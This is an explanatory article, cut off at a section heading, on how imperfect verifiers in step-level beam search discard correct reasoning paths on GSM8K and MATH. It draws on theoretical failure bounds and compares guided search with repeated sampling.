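# How imperfect verifiers discard correct reasoning paths during search

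## How a verifier steers a step-by-step search

Verifier-guided search uses two language models to solve multi-step problems, most often in mathematics. A generator writes solutions one step at a time, and a verifier scores the unfinished solutions. The search continues only from those with the best scores, so that it uses computing time on promising lines of reasoning and drops bad ones early. But every verifier makes errors. When a verifier gives low scores to every unfinished solution that would have reached the right answer, the search discards them all and continues only from solutions that lead to wrong answers.

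A generator produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. On a word problem, it might write a line of arithmetic, then a second line that uses the result of the first. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, write a solution as a list of steps and a final answer, $S = [s^1, \ldots, s^T, a]$, and the partial path after $t$ steps as $S^{(1:t)}$. A wrong number in an early line carries over into every later line that uses it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, observed that generators have no mechanism for correcting their own errors, so a solution that goes wrong soon becomes unrecoverable. Longer solutions are more likely to contain an error. If each step were right 95% of the time, independently of the others,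 a two-step solution would have no wrong steps about 90% of the time, and an eight-step solution about 66%.

### Sampling many solutions

The simplest remedy for a bad start is repeated sampling, in which the generator writes many complete solutions to the same problem, each from scratch. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measures the result in two ways. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct. Precision is how often one can pick a correct solution from those generated.

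To estimate coverage for $k$ samples, they draw a larger number $N$ for each problem and count the correct ones, $C_i$. The chance that a random $k$ of the $N$ include at least one correct solution is

$$1 - \binom{N-C_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k},$$

and coverage is the average of this over all problems. With 10 solutions of which 2 are correct, a random 3 contain a correct one about 53% of the time.

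A system can have very high coverage and still return wrong answers. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, but the accuracy of their best method for choosing a final answer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Some of that coverage is probably luck, since a solution counts as correct if its final answer matches, whatever the reasoning. Even Pythia-160M, a tiny model, reaches 57% coverage with 10,000 samples, though it solves only 0.27% of MATH problems in one try.

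In best-of-N, a system samples N solutions, a verifier scores each finished solution, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues used this method with 100 solutions per problem. With their 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions and then began to fall, which they attributed to the growing risk of sampling a wrong solution that scores highly. A ranking error can make the system return a wrong answer, but any correct solutions remain among the samples, so coverage is unchanged.

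### Step-level beam search

Beam search uses the verifier earlier. Its two settings are K, the number of candidates at each step, and b, the number of partial paths it keeps. The version in Yu, Li and Wang works as follows.

1. The generator writes K different first steps.
2. The verifier scores them, and the search keeps the b with the highest scores.
3. From each kept path the generator writes K/b next steps, which brings the total back to K.
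4. The verifier scores these longer paths. The best b replace the old list.
5. Lines 3 and 4 repeat until every kept path has ended or the search hits a limit on the number of steps (10 for grade-school problems, 30 for competition problems).
6. The search returns its b finished solutions.

An earlier version of this search, in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023), returns only the finished solution with the highest score, which measures the accuracy of a single answer. Yu, Li and Wang instead return all b solutions to measure coverage, because coverage is the upper bound on what any final choice could achieve. They found that guided search has higher coverage than repeated sampling with few solutions but falls behind as the number of solutions grows.

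In a sample problem paraphrased from Cobbe and colleagues, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person eat? The answer is 6. The table lists eight first steps that a generator might write, with scores made up for illustration. This example uses b = 2 and K = 8, and assumes that the generator never revises a total once it has written one.

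| First step | Can it still lead to 6? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Four batches of 2 dozen make 8 dozen cookies. | Yes | 0.84 |
| Four dozen cookies make 48 in all. | No | 0.81 |
| Two dozen is 24 cookies. | Yes | 0.77 |
| 4 × 24 = 96 cookies in all. | Yes | 0.74 |
| 4 + 2 = 6 dozen cookies in all. | No | 0.52 |
| 16 ÷ 4 = 4, so four people share each batch. | Yes | 0.33 |
| 4 × 2 = 8 cookies in all. | No | 0.30 |
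| 16 − 4 = 12 people. | No | 0.11 |

Four of the eight paths are valid, meaning that the generator can still reach the correct answer from them, so the valid fraction is one half. The search keeps the top two and deletes the other six. One of the two it keeps is valid ("8 dozen") and the other is not ("48 in all"), so the valid fraction is still one half.

In the second round, the generator writes four continuations of each survivor. The continuations of "8 dozen" are "8 × 12 = 96 cookies" (0.72), "half a dozen each" (0.58), and two mistakes with lower scores. The continuations of "48 in all" are "48 ÷ 16 = 3 each" (0.79), "she divides the 48 cookies among 16 people" (0.76), and two lines with lower scores. The search keeps the two highest-scoring continuations, which both build on the wrong total of 48. This is a selection failure because the candidates included valid paths and the search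 kept none of them.

From here on, every candidate contains the number 48, and both finished solutions give the answer 3. The search dropped the step "4 × 24 = 96 cookies in all", which needed only one more division, in the first round because its score was a few hundredths of a point too low. The search cannot recover that step, because line 4 overwrites the list and line 3 extends only what is on the list. Generating more candidates in the third round would not help, since all of them would start from the same two paths.

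### What the score estimates

Two kinds of verifier appear in most of this research, and their scores have different meanings.

An outcome value model (OVM) learns from final answers alone. The generator writes many solutions to each training problem (Yu, Li and Wang used 50 per problem for grade-school mathematics and 100 for competition problems), and a program labels each solution 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training copies that single label to every step of the solution and adjusts the model $f$ to minimise the squared error

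$$\sum_i \sum_t \left( f(S_i^{(1:t)}; q) - y_i \right)^2,$$

where $q$ is the problem and $y_i$ the label of solution $i$. It may seem odd to mark a correct opening line 0 because of a slip further down. Yu, Gao and Wang show why it works. Take a partial path $x$ that begins several of the sampled solutions. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives

$$f(x;q) = \frac{\text{number of solutions that begin with } x \text{ and end correctly}}{\text{number of solutions that begin with } x}.$$

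If ten solutions share an opening and seven of them end correctly, the best score for that opening is 0.7. The score therefore estimates the chance that a partial path will lead to a correct answer, and no one has to label individual steps. However, the proof describes an ideal minimum. A partial path several sentences long hardly ever appears twice in the same words, so the training data contain a single 0 or 1 for most paths, and the model has to infer the probability from similar paths. The estimate also depends on the generator, because a stronger one could reach a correct answer from openings where a weaker one would fail.

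A process reward model (PRM) is trained on labels for individual steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had human labellers read solutions to competition problems and mark each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping after the first mistake. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The labellers saw mainly wrong solutions that the current verifier rated highly, because those were the most useful for training it. To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct. A solution with three steps scored 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6 gets a score of about 0.51.

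A PRM of this kind judges whether the steps already written are correct, while an OVM estimates how likely they are to lead to a correct answer. In the cookie problem, "four people share each batch" is correct, and a labeller would mark it positive, but an OVM might still score it low if the generator seldom finishes from such an unusual start. A true but useless remark, such as "16 is an even number", deserves full marks for correctness but doesn't advance the solution. Yu, Gao and Wang therefore argue that search should use the OVM's forward-looking score. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) also want a forward-looking score, but one that estimates the probability that at least one continuation leads to a correct, properly reasoned solution. That probability is more relevant to deciding which paths beam search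 should discard.

Human labels are expensive, and the usual substitute makes the two kinds of verifier harder to tell apart. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) takes a step from a sampled solution, has a language model finish the solution N times from that point, and checks the answers. The step's "hard" label is 1 if any completion reaches the right answer, and its "soft" label is the fraction that do. The main dataset uses eight completions per step, so three correct answers give a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.375. *Math-Shepherd* trains its verifier on the hard labels, so although the verifier is called a PRM, its score estimates whether a partial path can still be finished correctly.

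These labels contain errors. Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with their own judgement on 160 steps from grade-school problems and found 86% agreement with four completions per step. Agreement fell when they used more completions, probably because at least one completion was then more likely to reach the right answer from a wrong step. Yu, Li and Wang, who trained their PRMs on the same public dataset, noticed noise and missing labels in it and suspected that this limited their PRMs' performance.

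Training methods have since changed. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions step verifiers trained on labels from formal verification tools. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier to reason in writing before it judges, rewarding it only for predicting the outcome correctly, and reports better step checking as a by-product. Newer PRMs are still learned models, and *VeriGate* (2026) describes them as vulnerable to bias and to mismatch with the data they encounter in use.

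### GSM8K and MATH

Most of the experiments use two sets of problems. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. *SPOT* (2026) reports a split of 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing.

MATH is a harder dataset of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, introduced by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, covering seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The opening questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often Level 1, and questions from the AIME, an invitational exam for strong high-school students, are Level 5. Levels are relative to the subject, so a Level 5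 problem in prealgebra may be easier than one in precalculus. Many studies test on the 500 problems, often called MATH500, that remained after Lightman and colleagues used the other 4,500 test problems to train their verifier.

Leading models have nearly solved both MATH and GSM8K. In 2021, the models Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. On Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a public leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro led in January 2026 with 96.40%, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, measured GPT-5 at 97.4% on GSM8K. Leading models have since improved much further. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, which requires full proofs.

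Small differences between scores near the maximum mean little, and some of the test questions are faulty. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that judged up to 42% of GSM8K questions invalid, whereas the dataset's creators estimated that under 2% had serious errors. The review must have counted much milder faults, since models match the official answers 97% of the time.

The two sets serve as test beds for studying search. A program can check their final answers, so an experimenter can take a partial path that the search discarded, finish it several times and see whether it would have led to a correct answer. Yu, Li and Wang used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, small open models that still fail often enough for search to make a difference.

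### Three kinds of distribution shift

A verifier learns from particular problems and particular generators' attempts at them. Its scores may become less reliable on out-of-distribution inputs, which can arise in three ways.

The problems may be harder than those in training. Yu, Li and Wang test this by training on Levels 1 to 4 of MATH and evaluating on Level 5. In a second test, they train on every level except Level 4, so that the missing difficulty lies between levels included in training. Hard problems are a shift only if the training data lacked similar ones, so a verifier trained on Level 5 problems may score them badly even though there is no shift.

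Problems of any difficulty may also be unfamiliar in subject or style. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM on questions from physics, chemistry, calculus and competition exams released after they assembled their training data. Choosing among 100 solutions per question, the PRM picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, against 61.3% for majority voting, which returns the most common answer. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only finished solutions and a verifier built from GPT-4.

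Finally, partial solutions may be unfamiliar to the verifier even when the problem is familiar. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason why a verifier trained on PRM800K, whose solutions came from a GPT-4 model, judged the output of open models less accurately than their own verifier did. Search creates a further mismatch because an OVM is trained on ordinary samples from the generator, whereas a partial path five steps into a beam search has passed five rounds of selection for high scores. This selection favours both paths that merit high scores and paths that the verifier overrates.

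Training a generator to score well has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues sampled 256 solutions per problem from a Mistral 7B generator, and their verifier chose a correct answer on 37.3% of the MATH subset, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. They then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, with a Math-Shepherd verifier supplying the rewards. On the same problems, both methods improved, but majority voting now led with 42.3% to the verifier's 41.1%. They concluded that the verifier was no longer good enough for the stronger generator.

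## How ranking errors remove every correct path

The selection failure in the cookie problem resulted from score differences of less than a tenth of a point. How often such failures happen depends on the size of the verifier's errors and on how many valid and invalid paths compete. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) combines these quantities in a formula for the minimum probability of failure at a step.

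### A model of the verifier's errors

Each partial path $x$ has a true value $V(x)$, which might be the log-odds that the generator will finish it correctly. The verifier's score differs from this value by two kinds of error:

$$\hat V(x) = V(x) + \beta(x) + \varepsilon(x).$$

The bias $\beta(x)$ is a systematic error, such as overrating long steps, and its size is at most a fixed limit $B$. The noise $\varepsilon(x)$ is drawn independently for each candidate from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. A trained verifier usually gives the same text the same score every time, so "noise" here means errors that follow no pattern from one path to the next.

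Joo and Klabjan count a path as valid if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer. Taken literally, this definition includes nearly every path, since a solution can always continue with "that was wrong, start again". Experiments need a stricter test, so Yu and colleagues count only paths that the generator finishes correctly in at least one of several attempts. Under both definitions, a path is either valid or not, even though one valid path may succeed in nine attempts out of ten and another in one out of a hundred.

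### A lower bound on failure

Suppose a step has $n_+$ valid candidates and $n_-$ invalid ones, and the search keeps the $b$ with the highest scores. The proof compares every candidate's score with a cutoff equal to the highest score any valid path would have without noise, plus a number $\lambda$.

A valid path stays below the cutoff if its noise is less than $\lambda$. This has probability $\Phi(\lambda/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Since the noise is independent, all valid paths stay below the cutoff with probability at least $\Phi(\lambda/\sigma)^{n_+}$.

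Invalid paths usually start from further down. Let $\Gamma$ be the gap, before noise, between the highest valid score and the lowest invalid one. Any invalid path whose noise exceeds $\Gamma + \lambda$ will pass the cutoff, which has probability

$$r = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right).$$

If at least $b$ invalid paths pass while every valid path stays below, the search keeps only invalid paths. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

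$$P(\text{no valid path kept}) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{n_+} \times P\big(\text{Binomial}(n_-, r) \ge b\big).$$

The second factor is the probability that at least $b$ of the $n_-$ invalid paths pass the cutoff, if each does so independently with probability $r$. Joo and Klabjan first prove the result for a search that keeps a single path, where this factor simplifies to $1-(1-r)^{n_-}$, and then extend it to wider beams.

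The number $\lambda$ has no meaning outside the proof. The bound holds for every value of $\lambda$, so one can choose the value that makes the bound highest. The resulting bound depends on the verifier only through the ratio $\Gamma/\sigma$, so doubling both the gap and the noise leaves it unchanged.

With any noise of this kind, the bound never reaches zero. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes the related point that pruning is safe only with a sound test, which learned verifiers generally do not provide. A sound test rejects a path only when no continuation could be correct.

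### Why sparse valid paths are in danger

Suppose a search keeps 8 of 64 candidates, with $\sigma = 1$, $\Gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$. If only one candidate is valid, it has a 0.5 probability of falling below the cutoff. Each of the 63 invalid candidates has a 0.159 probability of passing the cutoff, so about ten pass on average, and at least eight pass with a probability of 0.80. The search therefore loses the valid candidate with a probability of at least 0.5 × 0.80, or about 0.40.

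With four valid paths, all four have to stay below the cutoff, which has probability 0.0625, and the bound falls to about 0.05. With sixteen it is almost zero. The table also gives the bound for the best choice of $\lambda$ and the exact probability in a simple case where all valid paths have the same score before noise and all invalid paths score one point less.

| Valid paths among 64 | Bound with λ = 0 | Bound with the best λ | Exact probability in the simple case |
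|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.000008 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |

The verifier is equally good in all three rows. Its errors are nearly harmless when a quarter of the candidates are valid, because at least one valid path will almost certainly get a decent score. When only one candidate is valid, the same errors remove it more than half the time. A weak generator on a hard problem therefore makes selection harder in two ways, by producing fewer valid paths and more invalid ones that compete with them.

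In the simple case with one valid path, doubling the gap or halving the noise reduces the failure probability from 0.57 to 0.21. A verifier that scored at random would lose the path 87.5% of the time, because 56 of the 64 candidates are discarded. Keeping one path instead of eight raises the failure probability from 0.57 to about 0.89. A wider beam helps because more invalid paths must outscore the valid one at the same step to remove it.

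The bound is a minimum, so it does not predict how often a real search fails. It is often loose because $\Gamma$ compares the best valid path with the worst invalid path. A single absurd invalid path can increase $\Gamma$ and lower the bound without making the search any less likely to discard the valid paths. Joo and Klabjan also do not estimate $\Gamma$ or $\sigma$ for a real verifier.

In a test of noisier verifiers, a process reward model (PRM) guided Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, on 100 problems from MATH500, with independent normal noise added to the PRM's scores. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced the accuracy of ordinary beam search by 12.7% relative to search without added noise, and a standard deviation of 3 reduced it by 16.9%. A standard deviation of 0.1 appeared to help slightly, but this may be chance with so few problems. The losses were modest, as the theoretical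 model predicts when valid paths are common. Valid paths were probably common on most of these problems, since Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solves 70.4% of MATH500 without any search.

### More candidates, more lucky errors

When valid paths are rare, generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is valid. If each has a 1 in 64 chance of being valid, a set of 64 contains no valid path 37% of the time, and a set of 256 less than 2% of the time. But nearly all the extra candidates are invalid, and each could get a high score by chance.

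In the simple case above, suppose the search grows from 64 candidates to 256 but still keeps 8. If the 192 extra candidates include no valid path, the probability of losing the only valid one rises from 0.57 to 0.81. If they include three valid paths, so that the valid fraction stays at 1 in 64, the probability of losing all four is 0.43.

Joo and Klabjan's second theorem includes both effects, for a search that keeps one path. If each of $K$ candidates is valid with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of losing the correct path at that step is at least

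$$(1-p)^K + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \binom{K}{k} p^k (1-p)^{K-k}\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{k} \left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{K-k}\right],$$

where $\bar\Gamma$ is an upper limit on the gap. The first term is the probability that the generator writes no valid candidate at all. The sum covers every other case: for each possible number $k$ of valid candidates, it multiplies the probability of getting that number by the earlier bound on a ranking failure. Increasing $K$ shrinks the first term, but it also gives more invalid paths a chance to win. Joo and Klabjan conclude that extra candidates may not solve the problem, especially when $p$ is small.

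A lower bound cannot show that extra candidates do harm, and in the example they helped when the noise was normal and the valid fraction was fixed. *Whether or Where?* (2026) reports similar findings from simulations of best-of-N. With normal errors of constant size, results never got worse as the number of candidates grew to 512, and a proof extends this to any number. Results got worse with heavy-tailed errors, where very large mistakes are much more common than under a normal distribution. These simulations involved a single choice among finished answers, so they do not directly cover repeated pruning.

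Whether more candidates help therefore depends on which answers get the very highest scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that wrong answers can win even when their scores are normally distributed and lower on average, if those scores vary enough. Suppose correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A correct answer then scores above 3 about 2.3% of the time, and a wrong one about 6.7% of the time. Above 5, the figures are 0.003% and 0.6%. Adding candidates tends to raise the winning score, which makes it more likely to belong to a wrong answer. Joo and Klabjan's model excludes this possibility because it gives every candidate at a step the same amount of noise.

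*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) goes further and uses the gap and the noise to derive a maximum useful number of candidates.

### How the risk compounds

To succeed, a search has to keep at least one valid path at every step. If it does so with probability 0.95 each time, the probability that it still has one is about 0.60 after 10 steps ($0.95^{10}$) and about 0.21 after 30 ($0.95^{30}$). Yu and colleagues' searches have limits of 10 and 30 steps, though many solutions are shorter. A 90% chance of keeping a valid path through 30 steps would require a success rate of about 99.65% at each step.

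Joo and Klabjan state this as a limit on survival. If $\delta_t$ is the minimum probability of failure at step $t$, given what has happened so far, then

$$P(\text{path still valid after } T \text{ steps}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\delta_t)\right].$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is needed because the risk at each step depends on earlier choices. If a search keeps 8 paths and writes 8 continuations of each, up to 56 of the next 64 candidates can be valid when seven of the kept paths are valid, but at most 8 can be when only one is. A search that keeps few valid paths at one step is therefore more likely to lose all of them at the next.

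Errors also compound in repeated sampling, but they come from the generator rather than the verifier. Suppose the generator gets each step right with probability 0.8 and never recovers from a mistake. A 10-step solution is then correct about 11% of the time, and 64 independent samples almost always include a correct one. A 30-step solution is correct only about 0.1% of the time, and 64 samples include a correct one about 8% of the time. If a guided search kept a valid path with probability 0.95 per step, it would do worse than repeated sampling at 10 steps (60% against more than 99%) and better at 30 (21% against 8%). These probabilities are invented, but they show why compounding does not by itself count against guided search.

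### The same loss without a verifier

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a beam search in which a separate verifier model scores only the finished solutions. At each step, the search samples $N$ next tokens for every path it has kept and ranks the extended paths by their estimated probability under the generator.

He et al. construct a case in which the correct next token has probability $1/C$ and the search draws $N$ samples from each path. For any beam width from 2 to $N/2$, the search loses the correct solution at least half the time if $N$ is no more than $C^2/16$. If the correct token has a probability of 1%, that means up to 625 samples from each path. The correct token would appear about six times in 625 samples, so it is easy to generate, but unlikely wrong tokens also turn up and crowd it out.

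They then prove that if the search ignores tokens below a certain frequency, the number of samples it needs grows roughly in proportion to $C$ instead of $C^2$. The probability of dropping the correct path also falls exponentially as $N$ increases. This is more encouraging than the result for verifiers because sampling more tokens makes the estimated probabilities more accurate, whereas a trained verifier does not become more accurate when the generator writes more candidates.

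The guarantee also requires the correct path to be more probable than every competing path of the same length, by a minimum average margin per token. He and colleagues give an example where this condition fails. In it, a search that keeps one path loses the correct solution at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws, because the ranking is wrong on average.

Their analysis also supports pruning on long problems. The known guarantees for best-of-N can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with solution length, but limiting the part of the filtered beam search's error that comes from pruning requires only polynomial growth. In a simulation where each step succeeded with probability 0.8, methods that sample whole solutions got worse rapidly as solutions became longer, while beam search held up. The simulator was synthetic, and its final scorer had only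 a small error.

### When similar paths share an error

Independent noise is the least realistic assumption in Joo and Klabjan's model. Two candidates may differ only in wording, and a verifier that scores one wrongly will probably score the other wrongly too. Joo and Klabjan acknowledge that their assumption does not cover every kind of error. For errors that similar paths share, they use a second model, in which the error varies smoothly between paths that the verifier represents similarly. They base a search method on this second model.

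Shared errors can remove the protection that comes from having many valid paths. In the simple case with sixteen valid paths among 64, the probability of losing all of them was 0.0002. If the sixteen are rewordings of one idea and share a single error, their scores rise or fall together, and the probability becomes 0.50, so sixteen copies are no safer than one path. The earlier claim that the danger disappears when valid paths are common therefore holds only if those paths are different enough for the verifier to misjudge them separately.

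Errors shared among invalid paths can also make the beam more likely to lose a valid path. With independent errors, eight invalid paths must each be scored too high to fill the eight places. If the 63 invalid paths instead form seven groups of nine near-copies, each group with its own shared error, one large error can fill the whole beam, and the probability of losing a single valid path rises from 0.57 to 0.61. Correlation can also reduce the risk. If all 63 invalid paths shared one error, the probability would fall to 0.24, because only one error could raise them above the valid path.

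Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how strongly verifier errors cluster. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote eight solutions to each of nearly 25,000 mathematics problems, and automatic checkers marked the final answers. The correlation between errors on the same problem was 0.53. By a standard formula from survey statistics, eight solutions with that correlation carry as much information as about 1.7 independent ones ($8/(1 + 7 \times 0.53) \approx 1.7$).

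This is only indirect evidence about search. The checkers were fixed rules that compare final answers, and many of their errors came from the format of the answer. Correlation was almost zero for answers with text units and 0.59 for general symbolic expressions. Xin also did not separate shared errors from shared difficulty. If some problems produce many errors and others few, errors will cluster even when they are independent within each problem. This work includes no comparable measurement for the partial paths in a beam.

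### When the verifier prefers the wrong kind of step

The examples so far assume that valid paths score higher on average, but a strong enough bias can reverse that. In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) study a toy model in which a verifier scores steps by how often they lead to correct answers. Common steps score high because they work on most problems, so the verifier undervalues a rare step even on a problem that only that step can solve.

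Bu and colleagues give the example of comparing decimal numbers. Reading the digits from left to right shows that 3.9 is greater than 3.11, but deciding whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0 requires adding first. A verifier that has learned to reward the left-to-right shortcut will rank it above the calculation even in the second case, where the shortcut fails. They prove that this preference follows in their model, but warn against applying the result directly to large language models.

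Suppose the verifier's bias makes valid paths score half a point less than invalid ones before noise, which is a negative gap in Joo and Klabjan's terms. All other settings are as before. The probability of losing every valid path is then 0.95 with one valid path among 64 candidates and 0.96 with four among 256. When valid paths scored a point higher than invalid ones, the same increase in candidates lowered this probability from 0.57 to 0.43. Adding candidates at the same valid fraction helps only if the verifier scores valid paths higher on average.

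### Noise at early steps

Joo and Klabjan also assume that $B$ and $\sigma$ never increase from one step to the next, so scores are least reliable at the start, when the final answer is furthest away. The bounds above hold without this assumption. It affects only which steps are most dangerous, and it doesn't determine them by itself, because valid paths may be plentiful at the start and become rarer as the generator makes mistakes. In their abstract, they write that invalid paths become more likely to get misleadingly high scores as reasoning gets deeper, but their proof establishes only that the chance of having failed at least once grows with the number of steps.

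Some evidence suggests that scores are noisier at early steps. Cinquin and colleagues found that a PRM's scores were less closely related to correctness ten steps before the end of a solution than near the end. *PRM-BAS* (2025) reports that, on problems combining images and text, the verifier's training loss and the variance of its scores were both high at early steps.

The most direct measurement comes from a diffusion language model, which starts with every position in the text hidden and reveals them over many passes, in no fixed order. In *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning*, Zhan, Liu and Gao (2026) used a verifier to score the model's partly revealed solutions to GSM8K problems. They measured how well the scores separated solutions that would end correctly from ones that would not, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores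 higher than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The verifier's AUC was 0.77 when a solution was almost complete and 0.54 when almost everything was hidden.

Better training can only partly correct this. Zhan and colleagues prove that no verifier's AUC can exceed

$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{I}{2\pi_0\pi_1}},$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the shares of failures and successes, and $I$ measures how much information the partial solution contains about whether it will succeed. If the opening says almost nothing about the outcome, $I$ is close to zero and every verifier is close to guessing.

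They also calculated how often a cut would remove every candidate that later reached a correct answer. Keeping only the top-scoring candidate removed them all in 46% of cases at the first saved stage, 37% at the middle one and 20% at the last. Keeping four lowered the risk to 10% at the middle stage and 6% at the last, which agrees with the model, in which a wider beam is safer. In the actual search, coverage with eight candidates was 67.30% when one candidate was kept at each cut, compared with 81.05% for independent samples.

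An AUC calculated over many problems can make a verifier look better than it is. A search compares paths for the same problem, but a verifier can get a high AUC just by giving high scores on easy problems and low scores on hard ones. Zhan and colleagues' verifier had an AUC of 0.78 on finished solutions pooled across all problems, but it did no better than random choice when picking among eight solutions to the same problem.

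## Guided search against repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH

A ranking error does no harm if the search still keeps another valid path, so a formula for the risk at each step isn't enough to show whether guided search is worth using. Yu and colleagues compared whole searches with repeated sampling, which never discards a path, and counted how many problems each method solved. They posted the results in February 2025 and presented them that year at a workshop of the ICLR machine learning conference. The version in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, *On the Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Beam Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2026), replaces "search" in the original title with "beam search". The 2025 experiments already covered only beam search and left out methods that can go back to an earlier step. The figures below come from the 2025 version.

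### How the comparison works

Yu and colleagues used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators. For the experiments with an outcome value model (OVM), they trained each generator on the official training solutions for GSM8K or MATH, then started each OVM from a copy of the trained generator. For the experiments with a process reward model (PRM), they trained the generators on part of the public *Math-Shepherd* data instead, then trained a copy of each on the step labels to make the PRMs.

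The OVM and the PRM therefore guided different generators. Each search can be compared fairly with repeated sampling from its own generator, but the two verifiers have no common baseline. If the PRM's search trails repeated sampling by 30 points and the OVM's by 20, the PRM isn't necessarily the worse verifier, because its generator may do better at repeated sampling.

In the main experiment, the search kept b partial paths at each step and generated eight continuations of each. The values of b were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so K, the number of candidates at each step, ranged from 8 to 256. Repeated sampling generated as many complete solutions as the search returned, so a search with b = 32 was compared with 32 independent samples. A second experiment fixed b at 8 and raised only K, from 16 to 128. For each experiment, coverage on the GSM8K test set and MATH500 was averaged over three runs.

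### Coverage from 1 to 32 solutions

With one solution per problem, PRM-guided search beat repeated sampling on GSM8K by over 20 percentage points for both generators. The lead shrank as the number of solutions grew. At 16 solutions, repeated sampling was already ahead, and at 32 it led by about 5 points.

Search guided by the OVM lost its lead sooner on MATH, where repeated sampling overtook it at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. With 32 solutions, repeated sampling also led OVM-guided search on GSM8K by about 10 points and PRM-guided search on MATH by nearly 30. Guided search solved more problems as it returned more solutions, but its coverage rose more slowly than that of repeated sampling.

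A made-up example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the generator solves every problem in a set 30% of the time. One sample covers 30% of the problems, two cover 51%, four cover 76% and eight cover 94%. Suppose also that a verifier ranks the steps well on 55% of the problems and badly on the rest. A search with that verifier might cover 55% with a single solution, compared with 30% for one sample. But if the verifier misjudges the same problems at every beam width, the search stays near 55%, and repeated sampling passes it between two and four solutions.

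Real problems vary more than those in the example, and a wider beam does keep some valid paths that a narrower one would discard, but the example has the main features of the measured curves. Each independent sample is a new chance to solve a problem, whereas a verifier that scores the correct approach low will probably do so again. Yu and colleagues attribute most failed searches to this kind of selection failure.

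The solutions in a beam also resemble one another, because the algorithm doesn't require the 32 kept paths to have different openings. If the continuations of one early path score best, its descendants can fill much of the beam, and the search returns many versions of one approach. Varied solutions are better for coverage, because a second correct solution to the same problem doesn't increase it. Part of the search's deficit could therefore come from a lack of variety, even at steps where the verifier ranks paths reasonably.

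When the search still kept eight paths but chose them from more candidates (a larger K), coverage stayed flat or fell on MATH and on Level 5 problems held out of training. Going from 16 candidates to 128 also took much more computing time, because the search had to generate eight times as much text at every step.

Under the simplest model of verifier errors, in which the noise is independent and normal and valid paths score higher on average, more candidates should have helped at least a little. The flat and falling curves fit better with shared errors, a bias against valid steps, or occasional very large mistakes, but they don't show which of these is responsible. A bigger pool could also fill the eight places with near-copies of one well-scored step, which would reduce coverage even if the verifier's accuracy stayed the same.

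### Results by difficulty

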